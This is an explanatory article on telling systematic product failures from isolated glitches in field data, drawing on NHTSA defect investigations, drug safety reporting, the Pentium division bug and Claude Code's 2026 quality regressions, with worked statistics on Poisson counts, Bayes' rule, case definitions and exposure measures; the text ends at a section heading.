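# Telling systematic model failures from isolated glitches in field data

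## What makes a failure systematic

Manufacturers and regulators learn about many product failures from people who use the products. A driver tells a safety agency that a car lurched forward on its own, a doctor reports a rash after a new medicine, or a programmer posts that an AI coding assistant has become forgetful. Such a failure is systematic if it recurs at a raised rate because of a shared cause in the product's design, production, training or deployment. It is isolated if no shared cause makes similar failures more likely. Telling the two apart from field data, the evidence that builds up once a product is in use, is an old task in car and medicine regulation and a newer one for AI models.

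Someone usually has to decide whether to act after only a handful of similar complaints, before anyone knows whether they share a cause. Waiting exposes more people to the fault if it is real, but acting on a coincidence wastes money and may take a useful product away from people.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began investigating in early March. At first it could hardly tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. The cause was three separate changes to the product. Each affected a different slice of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance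 Issues* (2025) describes a similar case from August and September 2025, when complaints that looked like ordinary variation also came from three distinct bugs.

### Reports, incidents, signals and defects

A report is one account of something going wrong. An incident is one event in the world, which may have many reports or none. The reporting rate is the share of incidents that anyone reports, and usually nobody knows it. The number of reports can differ greatly from the number of incidents, even in a well-run system. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the EU's database of suspected side effects held 31.2 million reports at the end of 2025, covering 17.9 million individual cases. Follow-up reports on the same patient account for the difference. Counting each report as a new case would overstate the number of cases by about three quarters.

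There is no agreed definition of a single AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that the EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near misses. The paper leaves open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Anyone looking for patterns has to count each recurrence separately, because a database that merges them into one entry loses the number of times the failure occurred.

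A failure is whatever the product did wrong in an incident. A signal is a pattern in reports that merits investigation but does not yet establish a defect. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* page says that a signal does not directly mean the medicine caused the event. A defect is a systematic failure that a developer or regulator judges to need correction, though statutes and courts add their own definitions.

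Safety engineers use "systematic" more strictly. *What is the difference between Random Hardware Failure and Systematic Failure?* (GSEG, 2022) quotes the definition in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Under that definition, a systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can remove it. Random hardware failures, by contrast, include problems such as a worn-out component. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* notes that a backup does not help against a systematic failure, because the duplicate part has the same fault. That also applies to field data, but "deterministically" fits less well. A language model can answer the same request differently on two occasions, so a raised failure rate is a more workable test.

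### Four kinds of failure

A design fault is present in every copy of the product. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, asking for final answers of at most 100 words unless the task needed more. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line after four days. A small loss spread evenly across users is hard to detect from complaints because no group stands out.

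A production fault affects one batch and leaves the rest of the line sound. A model service can fail in a similar way because it runs on many machines, and the machines can differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists, among the faults of 2025, one that sent some requests to the wrong servers. Two people could have typed the same question on the same afternoon and only one of them would have encountered it. Sorting failures by batch or server reveals this kind of fault, which an average over all users would dilute.

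Other faults need a triggering condition, meaning an input, setting or environment that makes the failure likely. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness and repetition. Anyone who never left a session idle for an hour saw nothing wrong. Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or its own daily use, and needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

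Unrelated mishaps can look alike too. In December 2019 a petitioner asked the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to recall Tesla cars for sudden unintended acceleration. He eventually cited 232 complaints and argued that their volume indicated "a severe and systemic malfunction". The agency added 14 more and obtained recorded data for 118 of the 217 crashes it reviewed. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2021) reports no case in which a car accelerated without someone pressing the accelerator. In 97% of the relevant crashes the driver had pushed that pedal down to 85% or more, and in 90% the driver had not braked. The finding that drivers had hit the wrong pedal rests on slightly more than half of the crashes reviewed, because the agency had no recorded data for the other 99.

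A failure can be systematic even when the driver makes the mistake. If a car's controls make people more likely to press the wrong pedal, the layout is a shared cause of those mistakes. A second petitioner made this argument in 2023, and NHTSA denied that petition too. Claims Journal (2026) reported in March that the decision covered about 2.26 million vehicles and that the agency cited very few relevant incidents.

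### Rare failures with a shared cause

A rare failure can be systematic, though people easily mistake it for an isolated one. One example is the Pentium, an Intel processor whose division circuit had a fault in 1994. The chip looked up intermediate values in a table of about 1,500 numbers, and five entries were missing. When a division needed one of them, the chip used zero instead of two. Intel estimated that an error would occur once in 9 billion random divisions, or once in 27,000 years for an average user. *The Pentium Problem* recounts the critics' reply that a user was unlikely to divide a pair of numbers that triggered the fault, but that the chip got those pairs wrong every time.

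IBM, which sold computers with the chip inside, did its own analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?* gives IBM's result as one error in 100 million divisions, or one every 24 days for a typical user of financial spreadsheets. The two companies agreed about the fault, but their estimates of how often a user would encounter an error differed by a factor of about 400,000. IBM's error rate per division was 90 times Intel's, and the rest of the gap comes from how many divisions each company assumed a user performs. Intel's figures imply roughly 900 a day and IBM's about 4 million. On IBM's assumptions, 100,000 such users would together encounter about 4,000 errors a day, and each error would look like a one-off to the user affected, if they noticed it at all.

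The same problem occurs at a larger scale with language models. Suppose one conversation in a million goes wrong in a particular way. A developer who tries 1,000 conversations before release has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day should expect ten cases daily, each involving a different user and a different request.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make this precise. For each query they define an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If the $n$ queries in a deployment have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

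$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to fail. An overall failure rate of one in a million can mean that every query has the same tiny chance of failing, or that a handful nearly always fail and the rest never do. The Pentium division bug was an extreme case of the second pattern, in which an investigator has a trigger to look for.

Jones and colleagues also found that these largest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so they can be forecast from a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones. Intel's estimate similarly assumed that users divide random numbers.

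### How many failures are too many

The number of chances to fail is the exposure: vehicles, miles, implants, divisions, conversations. The base rate is how often the event happens without the suspected defect. Multiplying the base rate by the exposure gives the number of failures to expect if nothing is wrong. The actual number will scatter around that figure, and the Poisson distribution describes the scatter when failures occur independently and at a steady rate. If the expected number is $\lambda$, the probability of seeing exactly $k$ failures is

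$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

Suppose a product normally has two failures a month, and this month it has five. With $\lambda = 2$, the Poisson formula gives probabilities of 13.5% for no failures, 27.1% for one, 27.1% for two, 18.0% for three and 9.0% for four. These add up to 94.7%, so the probability of five or more is 5.3%. A healthy product will therefore have five or more failures in about one month in 19, and the chance of at least one such month in a year is 48%. A company that watches 100 such products should expect about five of them to have five or more failures in any month, even if all of them are healthy.

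Requiring more than five failures before raising the alarm reduces false alarms, where an investigator sees a pattern with no systematic cause, but it also increases missed defects. The table shows this trade-off for one month of data, assuming a real defect would double the rate from two failures to four.

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm (rate still 2) | Chance of missing the defect (rate now 4) |
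|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 63% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 79% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 89% |

Even the loosest of these rules misses a doubling more than half the time. With counts this small, a single month of data provides little information, whatever the threshold.

The right-hand column could also describe a growing user base. If the number of users doubled while the rate per user stayed the same, the expected count would rise from two to four, and the alarm at five would sound in 37% of months with nothing wrong. The count alone therefore cannot show whether the product got worse or gained users. The Poisson model also assumes that reports are independent, an assumption that fails when one incident produces several reports or when people complain after reading someone else's complaint.

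### Why most signals are false

A 5% false-alarm rate does not mean that 95% of alarms are real. How many are real depends heavily on how common true defects are among the things under watch, and Bayes' rule gives the connection. Take some invented numbers. A regulator watches 1,000 combinations of product and problem, of which 10 involve a systematic failure. Its test flags 80% of those ten, and 5% of the other 990. That makes 8 true signals and about 50 false ones. In symbols,

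$$P(\text{systematic} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14.$$

About six signals in seven are false, even though the test is reasonably good. A signal is still useful because it raises the probability from 1% to 14%. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would raise it to about 72%, so a signal should normally lead to an investigation before a recall.

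The starting figure of 1% deserves the most scrutiny. If the developer has just changed the product, 10% might be fairer, and the same signal then gives a probability of 64%.

Real figures fall in a similar way from one stage of review to the next. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. Its expert committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 validated by the agency and the rest by member states, and 26 of the 60 led to new product information. The thousand or so potential signals that went no further were not necessarily errors, since some may have concerned side effects that doctors already knew about. For cars, NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports 75,267 consumer complaints for 2019, of which 32,482 needed further review, and 88 formal investigations. The number of investigations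 is small partly because manufacturers often agreed to a recall before one began.

### Excess, cause and risk

Discussions of field failures often confuse three questions that need different evidence. One is whether there is an excess of failures over the number expected from the base rate and exposure. Answering it requires counting failures, and changes in reporting can distort the count. After NHTSA opened its review of the first Tesla petition on January 13, 2020, people filed complaints about 70 new incidents in under six weeks. Publicity seems a more likely explanation than any change in the cars.

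Whether the failures share a cause is a separate question. NHTSA counts incidents together when they involve the same or a similar part, the same way of failing and similar conditions beforehand. Such similarities are a reason to look for a common cause, but they don't identify it. The Tesla complaints were very similar, and explaining them still required the pedal data. A cause can also be established without an excess of failures. Once a mathematician had published divisions that the Pentium got wrong, anyone with the chip could reproduce the errors, so nobody needed to count complaints.

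Whether the risk is bad enough to act on is partly a value judgement. NHTSA's investigators use a matrix that plots how often a failure happens against how badly it could hurt someone and whether the driver would get any warning. In the agency's generic version, a potentially fatal failure that comes without warning falls in the top priority band at all but the lowest of five frequency levels. A failure that causes only minor injuries never reaches that band, however often it happens.

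Only this last question was in doubt for Anthropic's other change that spring. On March 4, 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It knew from its own tests that answers would get slightly worse, but it judged the loss acceptable and told users about the change. Complaints followed soon after, and the company knew the cause. On April 7, after hearing from more customers, it decided that it had judged wrongly and reversed the change.

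## Turning scattered reports into comparable cases

Counting failures requires first deciding which reports describe the same problem. If one driver reports that the engine cut out, another that the steering went heavy, and a third that the air bags didn't deploy in a crash, the cause could be three faults or one. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation does this sorting for cars sold in the United States. Government auditors have reviewed its files several times, leaving an unusually full public record of where the sorting went wrong.

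### From complaint to recall

Anyone, not just the vehicle's owner, can complain to NHTSA through a web form or a telephone hotline. The form has space for people to describe what happened in their own words. NHTSA also asks for the vehicle identification number, photographs, repair orders and police reports, and for permission to share the complaint with the manufacturer.

Manufacturers send far more, but much of it is less specific. Every quarter they report how many vehicles they have built and any claim that a defect killed or injured someone. They also send field reports, in which an employee or dealer describes a failure, and totals of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims. The totals are sorted by code, and NHTSA cannot trace them to a particular car without asking for more information. Manufacturers must also send their repair bulletins every month and report foreign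 recalls of similar vehicles within five working days. In 2019 the agency received more than 125,000 field reports and bulletins. It also looks at news stories, lawsuits, whistleblowers' accounts and social media.

In the next stage, data review, staff remove complaints unrelated to vehicle safety, such as those about poor upholstery or a bad road surface. The division responsible for each manufacturer reads the rest daily, while other staff run statistical tests on the manufacturers' data. When several complaints look related, an investigator groups them, searches crash databases and insurance records for more, and checks similar vehicles. The office then uses the matrix of frequency and severity to help decide whether to investigate.

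A formal investigation usually opens with a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA writes to the manufacturer and asks for the complaints and claims it has received, along with its technical documents on the problem. If doubts remain, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, which can include vehicle tests, inspections and letters to rival manufacturers. Most cases that reveal a defect end when the manufacturer agrees to a recall, though NHTSA can order one.

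In the next stage, recall management, the manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of when it knew or should have known about a safety defect, and must write to owners within 60 days after that. It repairs the vehicles free of charge and reports for at least six quarters on how many it has fixed. Complaints can then start the process again. In October 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a recall of Ford Maverick trucks after five owners reported that the rear-view camera still froze after the repair.

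NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 76,304 complaints, 38 new investigations and 1,008 recalls for the year from April 2025 to March 2026. That is about 2,000 complaints for every investigation, so spotting a defect depends largely on how well the agency groups related complaints.

NHTSA looks for a similar part, way of failing, preceding conditions and consequences before it counts incidents together. But an owner often knows only the consequence, and the investigator is still trying to identify the part. One part's failure can also have several consequences, so the test, applied literally, would separate a stalled engine from an air bag that didn't deploy, even if one switch caused both.

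### The GM ignition switch

That happened with cars made by General Motors (GM). Their ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position when the driver's knee touched the keys or the car went over a bump. The engine would stop and the power steering, power brakes and air bags would stop working, so a driver could lose control and crash without an air bag. DOT OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, follows the case through NHTSA's files. NHTSA had been receiving descriptions of the fault since 2003, but GM didn't begin its recall until February 2014. The recall grew to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and by June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims and 229 injury claims.

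Manufacturers sorted their reports into 24 broad vehicle codes, while NHTSA estimated that an average car has over 15,000 components, or more than 600 per code. Staff told the auditors that a faulty air bag component inside a seat could reasonably go under air bags, seats or electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA let them decide, and the ignition switch reports ended up scattered across different codes.

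| Date | What the report described | Who coded it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | Saturn Ion engine shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | NHTSA contractors | Unknown or other; headlight switch |
| March 2005 | Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when a GM employee's knee hit the key holder | GM | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | GM repair bulletin about keys turning by accident and electrical systems losing power | GM | Steering |
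| May 2007 | Pontiac Solstice turned off when a GM employee's knee hit the key ring | GM | Electrical |
| June 2007 | Fatal Cobalt crash in which the air bags did not deploy | GM | None of the listed systems |

A search for any one of these codes would have found one report, but a search of the text for "knee" would have found at least three.

A Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal Cobalt crash, dated February 2007, concluded that the ignition switch had probably moved to the "accessory" position and kept the air bags from deploying. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts turning off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. GM gave the report to NHTSA, where two employees reviewed the file in 2007, but neither noted the trooper's conclusion. One of them, an air bag investigator, did record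 that the switch had been in "accessory", but he blamed the air bags' failure to deploy on the long delay between the car's first and last impacts.

In September 2007 a NHTSA staff member proposed investigating air bags that had failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions. The proposal listed 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel turned it down in November and kept no record of why. Staff later told DOT OIG that the panel thought the drivers had not worn seat belts and the cars had left the road. The air bag investigator had also argued that complaints about air bags not deploying were about as common for these cars as for similar models.

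That comparison mixed crashes in which the air bags should have opened with crashes in which they had worked as designed, which occur with every car model. It also left out the stalls. The panel asked staff to keep watching, but only for crashes on the road, which would probably have excluded the Wisconsin crash because the car had hit trees. The employee doing this left in 2008, and nobody took over.

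The auditors' timeline shows how much a combined count would have added. For the period before November 2007, it lists ten complaints and field reports about stalls or the switch, and six accounts of air bags that did not deploy. One of the six, about a fatal crash in July 2005, connected the two groups because GM's documents on the crash showed both that the air bags had not deployed and that the switch was in "accessory".

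The auditors already knew the cause when they chose those entries, so the timeline makes the pattern look more obvious than it was at the time. Between 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the vehicles concerned, of which 72 mentioned an injury and three a death. The auditors also did not examine whether GM had told the agency everything it knew. Still, the trooper had found the connection by using a public website while trying to explain a single crash.

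### Forty-four seconds a complaint

NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or roughly 330 per working day. One employee initially screened all of them and spent about half his day on other work, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. He forwarded about 10% to eight colleagues who were more specialised. Nothing ensured that anyone would look at the other 90% again.

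The complaints were also hard to sort. The web form asked people to choose up to three affected parts from a list of 18, without defining any of them. The screener estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong parts and that about 25% had too little detail to establish a safety concern. If 20 owners reported the same fault, a search under the correct part might find only five to ten of their complaints.

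In 2013 the agency began requiring its specialised screeners to record why they dismissed a complaint. From then until the GM recall, it received 926 complaints about the recalled vehicles, and the first screener forwarded 27, or 3%. Eleven of the 27 were about front air bags that had not deployed. The specialised screeners closed them with the phrase "no actionable trend indicated" or "minimal hazard".

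In 2011 the Inspector General recommended that NHTSA record its reasons for not opening investigations. Scovel (2014), in *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*, told the Senate that the agency then began marking each rejected issue with one of those two phrases as a code. Such a code satisfies the recommendation but gives a later reader almost nothing to check. "No actionable trend" is also a poor reason to dismiss one complaint, since a single complaint cannot show a trend. If screeners close each complaint for that reason and nobody adds up the closed ones, any trend among them will go unnoticed.

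### Too broad and too narrow

Reports scattered across different codes can be brought together with a case definition, a written rule for which incidents count that covers the product and versions, what happened, the conditions and the period. For the GM cars, a workable first version would have included any listed model that lost power while moving, or whose front air bags did not deploy in a frontal crash. The investigator could then grade the cases by strength of evidence. A crash with recorded data showing the switch in "accessory" is strong, a stall after a knee touched the keys is weaker, and an unexplained stall is weaker still.

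The breadth of the definition matters a good deal. Suppose a defect causes ten extra complaints a year about a car that cuts out while moving. The table compares three definitions, using invented numbers and the Poisson formula from the previous section.

| Case definition | Usual complaints a year | Added by the defect | Chance that a sound car would draw at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss of power | 200 | 10 | about 25% |
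| Engine cut out while moving, then restarted normally | 4 | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| Engine cut out after something touched the key | 1 | 2 | 8% |

The defect is obvious only under the middle definition. The broad definition catches every case, but ten more complaints are hard to notice among 200. The narrow one removes nearly all the unrelated complaints, but it also misses eight of the ten real cases because their owners never noticed what had touched the key.

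Defining cases by symptom can also combine separate defects. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of Hondas whose engines did not restart after the automatic stop-start system had shut them off. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe into 1 Million Hondas Over Auto Stop-Start Failures* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 1,033,632, and NHTSA had received 701 complaints. The agency was already investigating the same symptom in many of the same models, but it kept the two groups separate because they appear to have different root causes and respond differently to repairs. If it had pooled them, a repair that worked for one group might have looked partly effective for all the vehicles.

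Narrow definitions also cause practical problems, because they often determine which vehicles are recalled. In March 2025 Cummins recalled 19 battery packs used in electric buses because of loose hardware inside them. After four amendments in five months, the recall covered 107. Volvo's recall of trucks with packs from the same supplier grew from 13 vehicles to 174. NHTSA is now examining how the companies decided which vehicles to recall, since they often widened a recall only after a vehicle outside it had failed. Each company had only a few of the vehicles, and the pattern was clearer across all the companies' vehicles together.

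Investigators should write the case definition before they count. Otherwise they can fit it, perhaps without noticing, to the reports that first caught their attention, and the count will look high whether or not the failure is systematic. Trying many definitions can also make a count look high by chance. Someone who tests 20 unrelated definitions on a sound product, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent excess. Definitions have to change as investigators learn more, but investigators should apply each new one to every report, including those they had dismissed, and keep the old count beside the new one. Ideally, they would then test the new definition on reports that arrive later.

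For an AI product, the "part" might be a model version, a system prompt or a group of servers. Few Claude Code users who complained of forgetfulness or repetition would have thought to mention that they had left a session idle, so developers need to log such conditions automatically.

### Duplicates, links and dismissals

Once the definition exists, someone has to work out which reports describe the same incident. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into burns from the side air bags of Ford Explorers, citing eight complaints from the public and four reports from the manufacturer's death and injury filings. A burned driver might well contact both NHTSA and Ford. If neither source contains duplicates and each report covers one crash, there were between eight and 12 incidents. Only matching the reports by vehicle and date would establish the exact number.

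Several incidents appear more than once in the GM files. NHTSA received information about the fatal Cobalt crash of July 2005 from a special crash investigation and again, eight months later, from GM's documents. Two complaints from December 2007 described the same crash. Counting reports can also undercount incidents, as when the Ion owner who wrote in 2003 described three separate stalls in one complaint. The safest method is to keep every report, give each incident its own number and link each report to the incidents it describes. It also helps to count affected cars separately from incidents, so that a fault recurring in one car does not look like a widespread problem.

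Publishing the report numbers lets others check the work. In 2011 auditors found that NHTSA's investigation files recorded the number of complaints but not which ones, so nobody could reconstruct the count. The agency now lists them, and its *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025) gives the reference numbers of all 63 complaints. Totals without such a list can still mislead. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the opening summary of a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, counts four incidents, based on one complaint and three social media reports that came with the petition. If the complaint is the petition itself, the evidence consists of three videos.

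Linking different symptoms of one cause is harder than removing duplicate reports. It is easier if the database has separate fields for what happened, what the reporter suspected and what an investigator later found, and allows several symptoms per incident. An investigator can then look for conditions that recur across symptoms. In the GM reports, searching for words such as "key", "knee" and "bump" would have linked incidents filed under different codes. Software can now do some of this grouping, but it needs the original text.

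One reason to keep the raw narrative permanently is that a code records someone's interpretation, and the person choosing it may have an interest in the result. According to NHTSA staff, some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid classifying an incident as a fire. But keeping the text is of little use if nobody reads it. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in the .docx format, which one of NHTSA's programs could not open. Of 13 Cobalt field reports that DOT OIG thought might concern the switch, NHTSA staff read only one before the recall. They noticed the gap after the recall, but comparing documents received with documents processed would have revealed it in the first quarter.

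Each dismissal should record a reason specific enough to be proved wrong later. If the reason is "The driver was not wearing a seat belt, and the car left the road," a colleague can check both facts and reopen the case if they learn that the air bags should have deployed anyway. In 2013, NHTSA declined 32 of 56 proposals to investigate light vehicles and recorded no justification for 18 of them. It listed rejected proposals as "monitored" but did not track who was monitoring them. Each dismissal should also have an owner and a date or number of new reports that triggers a second look. Otherwise, follow-up depends on someone remembering the case, and that person may leave, as happened in 2008.

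### Changes since the GM case

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the 2015 audit's recommendations. Starting in 2016, it reorganised the office, assigning investigators to manufacturers instead of vehicle systems. This should make a case like GM's easier to see. In 2010, a specialist in engines and speed control reviewed a Cobalt crash and, by his own account, would have noted only problems in his own area. The drawback is that a part several manufacturers buy from one supplier now falls to several teams. Screening has also become less strict. In 2019, staff judged that 43% of complaints needed further review, compared with the 10% that the single screener used to forward, although the two figures may not measure the same step.

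DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that much of the record-keeping still did not work. Documents were missing from 22 of 24 investigation files from 2018 and 2019. In all eight investigations sampled from 2021, staff had not followed written procedures. Investigators had not entered a priority score for 74 of 182 open issues, some of which involved fires and fuel leaks. The office kept its information in several databases that could not exchange data, including one for each of five divisions, and the auditors warned that investigators might therefore miss related defects. In one case NHTSA declined to investigate because it understood from a meeting that the manufacturer would act. Four months later the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember discussing the problem.

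Investigations were also slow. Preliminary evaluations in the 2018 and 2019 sample had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. In Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023), the agency's deputy head replied that NHTSA does not wait for an investigation to close before making a manufacturer fix a defect. That is a fair response to the concern about delay, but it does not address the problem of investigators being unable to find their colleagues' notes.

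NHTSA told the auditors that it had moved all its pre-investigation work into one system by September 2022 and aimed to add the rest by 2025. It is unclear whether this has made related defects easier to find. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists no audits of NHTSA between October 2025 and March 2026. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA had 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024. These figures cover the whole agency, so they do not show how many people still read complaints.

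## Choosing an exposure measure and a comparison rate

A group of petitioners asked NHTSA to reopen an investigation of Steeltex, a line of Firestone tires for light trucks, saying the agency had received 2,972 complaints about the tires by November 2002. NHTSA refused. Its *Denial of Tire Defect Petition* explains that an enormous number of these tires were on the road and that they failed less often than similar tires in similar use. In a later review, NHTSA counted 1,451 complaints of actual failures, with 51 injuries and six deaths, but the rate of property damage claims was generally close to the average for such tires, and often below it.

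That average did not show that every Steeltex tire was safe. Claims data also contributed to a 2004 recall of some of them, and the count of 1,451 excludes those. But the nearly 3,000 complaints were hard to interpret until someone divided them by the number of tires and compared the result with another rate. Both steps involve choices that can change the answer.

### Counting the chances to fail

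The number of units sold is usually the easiest exposure figure to get. But it counts a tire sold last week the same as one that has run for five years, and it still includes tires that owners have thrown away. In July 2001 NHTSA decided not to investigate certain tires that Ford had approved as replacements for Firestone's. One reason was that almost all the claims involving crashes concerned tires made in the late 1980s or early 1990s, which were almost certainly off the road by 2001 (The Auto Channel, 2001).

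Time in use is a better measure of exposure for faults that develop with age. Suppose a company makes a million tires, 400,000 are still running after five years, and 40 of those fail during the sixth. That is 40 failures per million tires made, but 100 per million still in use. The second figure is a hazard rate, the failure rate among units that have survived to a given age, and it matters more to someone driving on a five-year-old tire. The invented survival figure is plausible, since Firestone estimated that fewer than 40% of one group of its tires would still be in service after five years.

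Distance is a suitable exposure measure for parts that wear out through use. A tire's steel belts work loose partly because the tire flexes each time it turns, so two tires of the same age can be at very different stages of fatigue. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) calls mileage the ideal measure for this kind of fatigue. The agency didn't have mileage for many of the tires it tested, so it used tread wear instead.

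For other parts, the relevant exposure is how often they have to work. An air bag may sit unused for 15 years, so its reliability is better measured per deployment than per car, although the parties in the air bag inflator cases disputed which to use. Complaints that Toyotas accelerated on their own raise a similar problem. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) puts the rate of reported cases at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, or one per 1.4 billion miles. But according to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), in 68% of the Toyota complaints with a known starting speed, the incident began when the car was stationary or moving at less than 15 miles an hour. About half of those incidents happened while the driver was entering or leaving a parking space. A city driver who parks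 ten times a day has many more chances for such an incident than a motorway commuter who covers the same distance, so a rate per mile would make the city driver's car look worse.

The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in 2026 affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. If 1% of sessions had included such a break and the bug had affected all of them, the failure rate across all sessions would have been 1%. An investigator who suspects that a particular condition triggers a failure should therefore divide failures by the number of times the condition occurred, and also keep the overall rate in case the suspicion is wrong.

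### What reports leave out

Even a perfect exposure figure gives a rate of reports, which is not the same as a rate of failures. Once investigators have removed duplicates, the number of reports to expect is

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{reporting rate}.$$

Suppose two products each have a million units in use for a year, and each has 500 failures. Owners of the first report one failure in ten, which makes 50 reports, while owners of the second report one in fifty, which makes ten. The first product looks five times worse, although the two are equally reliable. If the first had failed only 100 times, each would have drawn ten reports, and the two would have looked equally reliable even though the first failed one-fifth as often.

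Dividing one product's report rate by the other's gives

$$\frac{\text{reports}_1/\text{exposure}_1}{\text{reports}_2/\text{exposure}_2} = \frac{\text{failure rate}_1}{\text{failure rate}_2} \times \frac{\text{reporting rate}_1}{\text{reporting rate}_2}.$$

If the reporting rates are equal, they cancel, and the comparison is fair even if the rates are unknown. Investigators therefore look for a comparison product whose owners are about as likely to complain. If they can't find one, they can still ask how different the reporting rates would have to be to explain the gap. A twofold difference between two report rates is weak evidence, because one product may have more vocal owners or an easier complaint form, but a hundredfold difference is hard to explain that way.

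### Choosing what to compare with

Some failures can only come from the product. *Questions and Methods in Surveillance Programs* (Lagakos and DuMouchel, 2006) gives the example of a fractured cochlear implant, a hearing device placed in the inner ear. But people get meningitis with or without the implant, so investigators of meningitis cases need the rate among comparable people who don't have the device. Suicide and psychosis among chatbot users require the same kind of comparison.

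A similar product on sale at the same time is often the best comparison, but its users may differ. Lagakos and DuMouchel give the example of hormone therapy. Observational studies had found that women who took oestrogen had no more heart disease than other women, and in some studies less. But in a large trial that assigned the treatment at random, the treatment increased the risk of certain cardiovascular problems. The results probably differed because the women who chose the treatment in the observational studies were different from those who didn't.

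Severity of use can mislead in the same way. Firestone blamed the Ford Explorer, an SUV, pointing out that tires of the types NHTSA was investigating drew eight times as many claims per tire on the Explorer as on the Ford Ranger, a small pickup. But the heaviest Explorer weighed about 500 pounds more than the heaviest Ranger, and Ford recommended a lower tire pressure for the Explorer. Ford also said that most of the Rangers with these tires had gone to northern states, where the cooler climate is easier on tires. NHTSA still found a higher rate on Explorers, though part of the eightfold gap reflected where and how people drove.

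The previous version of a product tends to have similar users, but it has been in use for longer. A new version can therefore look safer just because its parts haven't had time to wear out. The old version may also have been defective, so a similar failure rate doesn't show that the new one is sound. Comparing the same product before and after a change avoids some of these problems if nothing else changed at the same time. However, complaints often rise after a repair campaign is announced, which can make a product look worse while it is improving.

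A design target, such as a maximum failure rate set before launch, does not depend on anyone else's product. But a target covers all failures, while field data usually contain only the reported ones, so the reporting rate no longer cancels out. A product that fails at ten times its target rate, with one failure in ten reported, will appear to be on target. Targets are useful mainly when an investigator can count nearly every failure.

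The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had that advantage in a case that Lagakos and DuMouchel describe. In 2003, based on individual reports, it warned doctors that a new drug-coated stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, might cause more blood clots and allergic reactions than bare metal stents. A year later, the FDA had reviewed reports about bare metal stents and had results from a registry, which follows a known group of patients. Clots were no more common in the registry than in the trials before approval, and the FDA concluded that the new stent did not carry a higher risk.

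### Firestone tires and their peers

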